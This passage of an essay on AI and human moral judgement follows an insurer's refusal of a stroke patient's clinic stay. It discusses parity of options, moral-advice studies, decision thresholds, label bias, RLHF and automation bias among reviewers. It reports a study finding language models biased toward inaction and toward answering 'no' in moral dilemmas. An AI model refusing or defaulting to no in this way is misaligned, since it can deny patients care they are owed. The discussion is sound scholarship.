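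A patient can contest a refusal only if she is given the actual reason for it, and a model can write a persuasive reason that played no part in the decision. People do this too, so a reviewer's signature on the letter doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. The patient may also want the decision to come from someone who can understand what it is like to depend on a husband who forgets that she cannot stand. If it doesn't, she would have a complaint even if the refusal were correct.

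Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that the absence of right reasons always counts against using an autonomous weapon, but that a large enough moral improvement in its behaviour could outweigh this. By the same reasoning, a system that wrongly refused far fewer patients than the reviewer might still be the better choice. The reviewer may also fail to act for the right reasons, for example if she approves a request because she is behind on her weekly target.

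### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning*, the calculation that computers do, often better than people, from *judgement*. For Smith, judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about, so the thinker must care whether her picture of a situation is true and what will happen if it is false.

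The home support field in the stroke patient's record might read "lives with husband", which the system counts as support. A reviewer who cares what happens to the patient might wonder whether a man in his seventies can lift her, and read on until they find the line about his dementia. Smith holds that better reckoning will not by itself produce judgement, but he does not rule out that a machine could someday judge in this way.

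Smith's distinction applies most clearly to owning a decision, because owning a decision partly means caring about the outcome. It is less certain how well it applies to noticing. It suggests that systems without this commitment will overlook things that would make a committed person stop, and researchers can test that prediction. The insurer could also program its system to check every "lives with" entry against the nursing notes. Somebody would have to care enough to ask for the check, as Smith could reply, but that person could be a designer who never sees a request.

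### Choices between options on a par

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, considers cases where further noticing and weighing would not help. She argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose the reviewer compares three weeks in the clinic with a home package of therapy and a paid carer. The clinic offers more intensive treatment and gives the husband a rest. The package keeps the couple together, which matters because one of them is easily confused when alone. She finds neither option better. If they were exactly equal, adding one hour of care a week to the package would make it the better option, so if she still finds neither better with the extra hour, they were not equal.

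A system that gives each option a single score cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Engineers could have the system score the options in several defensible ways and pass the case to a person whenever the scores rank them differently. That might identify many hard choices, but a person would still have to make them. According to Chang, a person can do so by *committing* to one option, and she thereby gives herself a reason for it that she did not have before. A system could pick an option at random, but nobody would have committed to it.

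If Chang is right, some choices call for a person, though not necessarily the reviewer. If the insurer is willing to pay for either option, the reviewer should ask the couple which they want, because they will live with the result. When the choice is about how to spend the scheme's money, the insurer could commit itself as an institution, through a committee that settles the question for all such cases. If each reviewer made her own commitments, two women with the same stroke and the same home could get different answers, and the one who got less could fairly complain.

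### Tests that compare moral advice

None of these arguments shows that a machine could not notice, weigh and decide as well as a professional does. That has to be tested, and many existing tests have little in common with the reviewer's work. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a reference such as the opinions of online volunteers, even though reasonable people may disagree about the right answer. Only one paper required models to pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

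Several well-known studies ask people to rate moral writing. In one, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on several qualities, including intelligence and trustworthiness. However, undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to GPT-4's style.

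A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. The Decoder reported from the preprint that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and that they rated GPT-4o's higher for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such studies, given how difficult the column's questions are.

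The raters in that comparison had no special knowledge of ethics, and GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed both weaknesses in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its style would be similar to his. The raters were 100 online participants, 69 business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded.

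The model's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale of usefulness, which was not a significant difference. When raters had to choose between the two, they preferred the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only eleven of them took part in this comparison, too few to rule out a clear preference either way.

In the main experiment, with 642 participants, people chose a human adviser in 72.6 per cent of cases before seeing any advice. After reading both answers, they preferred the human's in 53.2 per cent of cases when the sources were labelled and 46.3 per cent when they were not. The texts were the same in both conditions, so some of the resistance to moral advice from machines is a response to the label.

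These studies measure how useful or convincing moral advice seems to readers. They provide little evidence about the ability to notice a dilemma, because somebody who writes to an advice column has already noticed one and described the relevant facts. The reviewer has to find those facts in a long record, where the important line looks like any other.

### Tests of noticing

Kilov and colleagues tested the parts of moral judgement separately, in two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. For each of 12 published scenarios, the models and a group of lay people listed the relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and identified what further information would help. The researchers picked the best lay answer to each scenario, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did significantly better than the lay people at identifying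 the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any part.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, from which the researchers had removed morally loaded words and in which they had hidden the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than the lay people at noticing, including two that had done better in the first experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest, but the deficit was modest: using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a judge would prefer the lay answer to Claude's about 59 times in 100. Two models also did worse at weighing. None differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

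This pattern supports the complementarity argument where it most needs support, because the reviewer is noticing something when she stops at the line about the husband. But the moral philosophers added to the second experiment did no better than the lay people. Either their training does not help with such cases, or lay judges cannot recognise when it does. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but both make it harder to assume that a professional has a special advantage.

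Four of the same researchers have since become more optimistic about machines. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. The models did this with and without added distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. The researchers then measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The distractions often changed the number of features listed, but the content remained stable for all eight models.

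This is good evidence that irrelevant material does not easily change newer models' judgements, but weaker evidence that they pick out the relevant facts, because a model that misses the husband in both versions would also count as stable. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the plain cases. They also favoured cases whose vocabulary scored highly in a moral dictionary, so that each would be a clear example of its kind. The nursing note in the stroke patient's record contains no moral vocabulary, and a reader can see its importance only by connecting it with the lifting.

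### Machine bias and human inconsistency

A model that identifies the right features can still decide badly. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Where a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the insurer asks whether to pay for the clinic and when it asks whether to refuse. The researchers traced the biases mainly to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. They tested models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

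People also answer moral questions inconsistently, even when the wording stays the same. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In the controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average.

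Professionals also disagree with each other. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges all agreed to impose a prison sentence in only three. In one case, the average sentence was about a year and the longest was 15 years.

The two kinds of failure harm patients differently. When reviewers are inconsistent, whether a patient gets treatment depends partly on who reviews her request and perhaps on the time of day. A biased system gives similar patients similar answers, but it disadvantages the same kind of patient every time. The insurer can look for the bias by asking the system the same question in both forms, and correcting it then benefits everyone. A reviewer is harder to test this way because she may remember the case. But a hundred reviewers are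 unlikely to all make the same mistake, whereas one system can repeat a mistake on every request before anyone finds it.

### AI as a corrector of human moral error

If people are this inconsistent, a machine might help with moral judgement as well as prediction, as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer propose in *Moral AI* (2024). They point out that people often make moral mistakes by their own standards, because they overlook a fact, get confused or favour someone for a reason they would reject on reflection.

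Their main example is deciding who should receive a kidney. Researchers would first ask people which features of a patient should count. They would then show people pairs of patients, ask who should get the kidney, and train a model to predict the answers. The researchers could correct the model for ignorance and bias, for instance by removing the influence of a feature that people say should not count. The corrected model would estimate what people would decide if they were better informed and more impartial. A tired doctor could use it to check her own decision.

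This is a serious alternative to the complementarity argument, because it drops the assumption that machines calculate and people supply the ethics. The insurer's system might show the reviewer that she approves similar requests less often on Friday afternoons, or that she is more generous when the hospital doctor writes well. The reviewer and the system could still complement each other, but both would contribute moral judgement and make different mistakes in it. When they disagreed, she would have to tell which of them was right, as she does with predictions.

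People would still supply much of the ethics in such a scheme, but they would do so earlier. Somebody has to choose whose opinions to collect and decide that, say, a patient's age may count but her income may not. A model trained on majority opinion may also reproduce a prejudice that most people share without recognising it. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a related criticism, that moral values change with culture and experience, so an artificial adviser should prompt people to reflect instead of settling the question for them. For the reviewer, this could be a system that prompts her to consider who will do the lifting at home. It would help her notice the husband, and she would still decide how much his illness should count.

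Exceptions are particularly hard for a corrector to handle. If past reviewers seldom considered patients' home circumstances, the system will flag the approval of the stroke patient's request as unusual, just as it would if the hospital doctor's letter had simply charmed the reviewer. Wood and Rebera's point about practical wisdom is more persuasive here than as a claim about what machines can learn, because departing from the pattern may be the right decision. The system could prompt the reviewer to name the fact that made the difference. If she names the husband's dementia, it could show her last month's refusals in which the carer was also ill but the doctor's letter was badly written, so that she can consider whether she would now approve those too.

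## Whether calculation can be separated from value judgement

The reviewer can add her moral judgement to the system's estimate only if nobody has already built a moral judgement into it. The third premise of the complementarity argument assumes that such an estimate is possible. The clearest model of a decision divided between calculation and moral judgement comes from economics.

### Prediction and judgement in economics

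Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat recent AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. In their model, judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. If the bank knew whether the transaction was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. Because it doesn't, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to let a fraud through. Working this out takes time and effort, and a better forecast of fraud does not provide the answer.

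The basic model has two possible states of the world, a safe action whose value is known, and a risky action whose value the decision maker has to work out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient is equally likely to recover quickly or slowly. Home therapy is the safe action and is worth 6 in either case. The clinic is the risky action. For each kind of recovery, it is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to her household, and the reviewer can find out which only by thinking about it.

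- With neither prediction nor judgement, the reviewer expects the clinic to be worth 5, so she chooses home therapy and gets 6.
- With prediction alone, she knows that the recovery will be slow, say, but the clinic is still worth 5 on average as far as she can tell. She gets 6 again.
- With judgement alone, she knows what the clinic would be worth after either kind of recovery, but not which kind to expect. She chooses it only if it is worth 10 both ways, which happens a quarter of the time, and averages 7.
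- With both, she chooses the clinic whenever it is worth 10 for the recovery that will actually happen, which is half the time. She averages 8.

Prediction adds nothing here without judgement and 1 with it. As machines learn to predict more situations, good judgement improves the outcome in more of them and so becomes more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are generally complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. If it is too difficult, people don't find it worth doing even when they have a prediction. In their formal model, when judgement is very easy, a person can work out the values for every situation in advance, and making judgement even easier reduces the value of a prediction. A reviewer with two minutes for each request is probably closer to the case where judgement is too difficult.

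The model assumes that only people can judge, but the paper also says that people can encode judgement in a machine. If people already know the best action in each situation, as they often do in driving, a programmer can write it into the machine. The paper speculates that machines will handle common situations this way, and that people will judge the less common ones that a machine can still predict. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an earlier working paper by the same authors, adds that not all human judgement complements AI, and that people will delegate some decisions even when human input would have improved them.

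Judgement in this sense need not be moral. The bank could count only the profit it loses by refusing an honest customer, and the model would work just as well. In the stroke case, the husband's exhaustion affects the decision only if the person assigning the values decides to count it.

### The threshold behind a refusal

Suppose the system estimates *p*, the probability that a requested treatment is unnecessary. Let *W* be the loss from refusing a treatment the patient needs, and *U* the loss from paying for an unnecessary one. Both include money and whatever harm the insurer thinks should count.

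If the insurer refuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it pays, the expected cost is *pU*. Refusing is better when (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller than *pU*, which rearranges to

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *U*).

A patient's request is refused when *p*, the estimated probability that refusal is correct, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong refusal and a wrong approval are equally bad, and 0.9 if a wrong refusal is nine times as bad. A request with *p* = 0.7 is therefore refused under the first threshold and approved under the second, although the patient, the medical evidence and the estimate are the same.

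The insurer's five-point rule implies a ratio of this kind, even if the committee never discussed one. If the clinic never prevents anyone from walking who would have walked after therapy at home, a gain of four percentage points means that 4 in 100 such patients walk because of the clinic, and it makes no difference to whether the other 96 walk. If "unnecessary" means making no difference to walking, *p* is 0.96 for the stroke patient. Refusing whenever the gain is below five points means refusing whenever *p* is above 0.95, which is the right threshold if a wrong refusal is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary stay.

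| How bad a wrong refusal is, compared with an unnecessary treatment | Threshold | Request with *p* = 0.7 | Stroke patient, *p* = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.50 | refuse | refuse |
| 9 times as bad | 0.90 | approve | refuse |
| 19 times as bad (the five-point rule) | 0.95 | approve | refuse |
| 30 times as bad | 0.97 | approve | approve |

The stroke patient's ratio is 19, and the committee grants her three weeks only if it is at least 24. Reasonable people could disagree about that threshold. A reviewer who sees only the word "refuse" cannot separate the committee's choice of threshold from the medical estimate. The reviewer doesn't know whether the request fell just short or had no chance, and so cannot work out what decision a different threshold would give.

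### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the same problem arises within science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, and the argument from inductive risk is that scientists have to weigh the consequences of such errors.

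Heather Douglas, one of a later generation of philosophers who took up this argument, extends it in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* to decisions that scientists make long before they announce a conclusion. In a paper from 2000, she discussed experiments on the toxic chemical dioxin, in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers for tumours and disagreed about some of them. Counting borderline slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous, while counting them as healthy makes it look safer. Someone therefore has to decide which error to risk before anyone can calculate a cancer rate.

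In Douglas's view, values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but they are not themselves evidence. Wanting dioxin to be banned, for example, is no reason to think that it causes cancer.

The insurer's figures of 62 and 58 per cent depend on similar decisions about borderline cases. Somebody had to read old records and label each patient as walking unaided or not. Some patients could cross a room but not a street, and some records stopped after two months. If the labeller counted every doubtful patient as walking, and more of them had stayed at home, the clinic's estimated benefit would shrink. That choice alone could be why the estimate is four points and not five or more.

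### What the system predicts

Choosing what to predict can also involve a value judgement, and a case from American health care shows how much harm that choice can do. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helped health systems select patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they could also see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what it was predicting. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, while those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

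The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

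The difference arose because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To estimate the effect on admissions to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

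Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer used data on more than 3.5 million patients to confirm the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a different target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

Using cost as a measure of need treats people who could not get care as if they had not needed it. That is a moral mistake, and the manufacturer could make it without anyone thinking that they were deciding a moral question. Its original choice had some practical basis, since sicker people do tend to cost more and insurers have good records of costs.

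Methods now exist for catching such mistakes. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the term *label bias* for training a model on a biased substitute for what its designers want to predict, and tells evaluators to ask whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool that compares three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased target. People still had to include chronic conditions among the targets and decide that differences between Black and White patients were the bias to look for.

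Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their economic model does not cover which measures a prediction is based on, and suggest this as a subject for further research. In their model, the machine predicts the state of the world that matters to the decision, and the person then judges what each action would be worth in that state. But somebody chose to have the insurer's system predict whether the patient will walk, rather than whether she can wash herself or whether her husband can look after her without getting hurt.

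### Data, categories and human preferences

The choice of data raises similar questions. Earlier reviewers decided which stroke patients went to a clinic, so the system's figures for inpatient rehabilitation come from patients they approved. If they mostly approved patients with healthy partners and persistent doctors, the figure of 62 per cent may be less accurate for everyone else. Statisticians can correct for some of this, but they must first decide which groups to check, and each check costs money. The choice of categories raises questions too, since the home support field counts any husband as support.

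Developers often build human preferences into language models deliberately. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers after the model's initial training on text and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these preferences. They then adjust the language model to produce highly rated answers more often without moving too far from its original behaviour.

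Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a formula for the standard version of this last step. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's reward and λ sets how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour. When λ is small, rewards have a strong effect.

Suppose the insurer uses a language model to summarise records for the reviewer. Before this training, the model is equally likely to write a short clinical summary or a longer one that mentions the husband's dementia. The people who compared answers preferred short ones, so the short summary has a reward of 1 and the longer one 0. With λ at 0.5, training lowers the probability of the longer summary from 50 to about 12 per cent, and with λ at 0.2, to below 1 per cent. These people may never have seen a stroke patient's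 record, but their preference affects whether the reviewer learns about the husband's dementia. Unlike the five-point rule, this preference does not appear as a threshold that the reviewer could question.

Gans proves that such training improves results if the purpose is fixed and the reward measures it correctly. If users have different purposes, it can be better to keep the original variety of answers and choose among them afterwards. His proof compares strongly trained models with an ideal chooser who always picks the best available answer for each purpose. The insurer could imitate this chooser by having the system write several summaries and checking each for facts about the household, though somebody would have to think of checking for them.

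### Showing the reviewer the probability

Defenders of the third premise can reply that much of this is bad design. The insurer could train the system only to estimate *p*, show that estimate to the reviewer, and publish the values of *W* and *U* that it uses. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner similarly in 1956, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others act on them.

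Rudner had anticipated this answer. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and has to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. He was right that the decision does not disappear, but it often makes no practical difference. If the true figure could lie between 0.6 and 0.8, an insurer with a threshold of 0.9 for denying a request should approve it regardless. The problem is serious only when the range includes the threshold, and the insurer can tell the reviewer when it does.

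Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results, and argues that, for practical reasons, advisers cannot avoid value judgements. The reviewer's screen must also present results in some form, and a designer who replaces the percentages with amber and red has to choose where red begins.

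Gans gives a separate reason to keep values out of the training. Developers can make a system cautious by penalising wrong refusals more heavily while it learns. If learning were perfect, this would lead to the same decisions as applying the threshold afterwards. But data and computing power are limited, and Gans shows that under certain conditions the penalties reduce the gain from distinguishing one case from another, so the system's estimates move closer to the average.

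Suppose that a system trained without such penalties gives half of all requests a *p* of 0.95 and the other half 0.45. With a threshold of 0.9, the insurer refuses the first half. A system trained with penalties might instead give estimates of 0.85 and 0.55, because it has put a fifth of each group in with the other. No estimate now exceeds 0.9, so the insurer pays for every request. The reviewer cannot fix this by moving the threshold, because she cannot tell which requests are in the wrong group. Gans says that this result may not hold under some common ways of scaling the penalties.

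Penalties in training can also lead the reviewer to count the same value twice. By Gans's formula, a system that has learned to treat wrong refusals as nine times as bad will report 0.21 when its real estimate of *p* is 0.7. If the reviewer takes this number for a probability and applies her own threshold of 0.9, she will refuse only when the real estimate is above about 0.988. She would then be treating a wrong refusal as 81 times as bad, though she and the developers both think it is nine times as bad.

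Showing her an honest probability avoids this, if she can use it. Gans describes a 2023 study by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists received an AI system's probabilities for medical diagnoses. The researchers had told them that the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that findings rated at 70 per cent are present about 70 per cent of the time. Many radiologists still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. The combination did so badly that the researchers recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI system, but not both.

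Gans suggests that designers could keep values out of the training but make the output easier to use, for instance with risk bands or an explicit recommendation. A recommendation alone would bring back the screen that shows only "refuse". The insurer could instead show the recommendation with its grounds: the stay has a 96 per cent chance of making no difference to the patient's walking, and the insurer refuses above 95 per cent because it treats a wrong refusal as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary stay. A reviewer who disagreed with that ratio could then say by how much.

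This deals fairly well with hidden thresholds but much less well with a badly chosen target. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the simulated correction raised the share of Black patients at every cut-off above the median, so choosing a different cut-off would not have solved the problem. The scores accurately predicted cost, which was the wrong target. A doctor who knew this could have made some allowance for it, but she would have had to guess how much to allow for each patient.

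The stroke patient's reviewer has the advantage of seeing on her screen that 62 and 58 per cent are chances of walking, and that nobody has estimated whether the husband can cope. She could give more weight to a wrong refusal in this household, but she would still be applying that weight to a *p* of 0.96 that concerns only walking. If "unnecessary" meant that the couple would manage just as well without the clinic, *p* might be 0.3, but she has no means of calculating it. She could estimate it herself, but then she would be supplying the prediction as well as the moral judgement. The system could supply that prediction only if somebody had decided, before it was trained, that the husband matters.

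## Whether professionals in the loop use their moral judgement

Suppose the insurer has designed the reviewer's screen as honestly as it could. The screen shows the two chances of walking, the threshold and the reason for it, and the nursing notes are one click away. The argument's fourth premise is that the reviewer will open the notes, see the line about the husband and let it affect her decision. Researchers have tested parts of this premise on physicians, recruiters, bank staff and child-welfare workers.

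### Why a reviewer might sign the refusal

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite information against it, as the reviewer would if she read about the husband's dementia and signed anyway, assuming the system had accounted for it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as she would if she saw no warning about the patient's home and concluded that all was well there.

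*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one encounters. After seeing a gain of four points and a threshold of five, the reviewer may wonder whether the true gain is nearer five, and never ask whether walking is the right thing to measure. Her own first impression can also be an anchor. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians often dismiss correct AI suggestions because they prefer their initial judgement. Anchoring can therefore make a professional rely on a system too much or too little.

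Time pressure can produce the same pattern without any misplaced trust. A reviewer who must decide two hundred requests by evening may know that home circumstances matter and still not have time to read the nursing notes.

Loyalty to the employer has a different effect, which is to stop the reviewer from acting on her moral judgement. She reads the notes, thinks the refusal unfair and signs it anyway because she believes her job is to apply the insurer's rules. Giving her more time would not change this, because she has already noticed and weighed what matters.

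Professionals can also trust a tool too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where somebody could in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Predicting the stroke patient's recovery is also a forecast, so the reviewer could plausibly trust the tool too much or too little.

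### Physicians who received wrong advice

The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. All of them had been trained in AI, and they were free to reject the advice. Those who received advice without errors averaged 84.9 per cent, while those whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

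Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study from November 2026 in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) mentioned without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

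One group had to form a view before seeing the system's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to keep people from anchoring on the machine. It did not improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for physicians who saw the system's answer first.

These figures are slightly less damning than they look. In the last block the system was always wrong, so physicians had to reject its advice to answer correctly, and on average they did so more than half the time. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which may have made the task harder regardless of the advice. Neely adds that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

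The study measured diagnostic accuracy and involved no ethical questions, but it still matters for the reviewer because having her judge first is an obvious safeguard. She could write "approve, because the husband cannot lift her" only if she had already read the nursing notes, since judging first changes the order in which she sees information but does not by itself give her more of it.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

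An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closer to ethics because it studied discrimination. European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals with the final say prevent it.

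The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work, and played a trust game, which stood in for repaying a loan. In the game, each applicant received 100 units of an experimental currency, saw an investment turn them into 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender. On average, the applicants got 61 sums right and returned 108 units.

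The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered accuracy from about 91 or 92 per cent to about 85 per cent. All of these figures may be too high, because the researchers did not check them on a separate set of applicants.

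Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The screen showed the AI's overall grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to it. Participants with the generic AI could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers had also told them that this AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so they did not have to detect the bias themselves.

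Participants followed the AI's advice surprisingly little. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but participants with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

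The advice nevertheless changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women overall, although 51 per cent had said they preferred men. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

A weak influence can have such effects because it pushes everybody in the same direction. If the generic AI had changed one choice in twenty, more than half of the participants would still have made all 12 of their choices as they would have alone. But about 286 of the group's 5,724 choices would have changed, mostly to the disadvantage of women and Italians.

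Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The participants rejected clear advice 45 per cent of the time, so they were hardly deferring blindly. However, those who used the generic AI discriminated in the direction it favoured. A professional can be too sceptical of a system to benefit from its accuracy and still be partly influenced by its bias.

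Their overrides were not obviously moral either. Before choosing, the participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and Germans tended to favour Germans and Italians to favour Italians. These preferences affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. People often overrode the fair AI in favour of the applicants they had preferred from the start, whereas the complementarity argument assumes that people override a calculation for moral reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite similar evidence from courts in Kentucky, where judges with a risk-assessment tool overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

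The design made moral judgement hard to exercise in one respect. The professionals saw only the characteristics the AI was given, so no pair included anything like the husband's dementia. They could still refuse to count gender and nationality. The researchers paid them for picking good performers but not for fairness, which roughly resembles many people's working conditions.

Thirteen participants volunteered for follow-up interviews and small-group workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, says that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". The participants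 thought they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances, but they asked for clearer guidance on when to override one and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had been right.

We cannot tell from thirteen volunteers how common this attitude is, and it is not always bad. A bank employee who lends according to her own sense of fairness is using money that others entrusted to the bank. Given the preferences these professionals stated, a firm with strict rules against discrimination might also be fairer than its staff. The effect of loyalty depends on what the employer asks for. A loyal reviewer will check the nursing notes if the insurer's guidelines tell her to consider who will care for the patient at home, but she will not act on what she finds there if her manager wants fewer approvals.

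### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from real recruitment decisions is more favourable. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people, usually 15 to 25 for each vacancy. Since 2023, the portal has first shown them 100 candidates recommended by an AI system, which they can examine before searching or skip.

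Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's. A ratio of 1 means both had the same chance, and a ratio below 1 means women were under-represented compared with their share of the available CVs.

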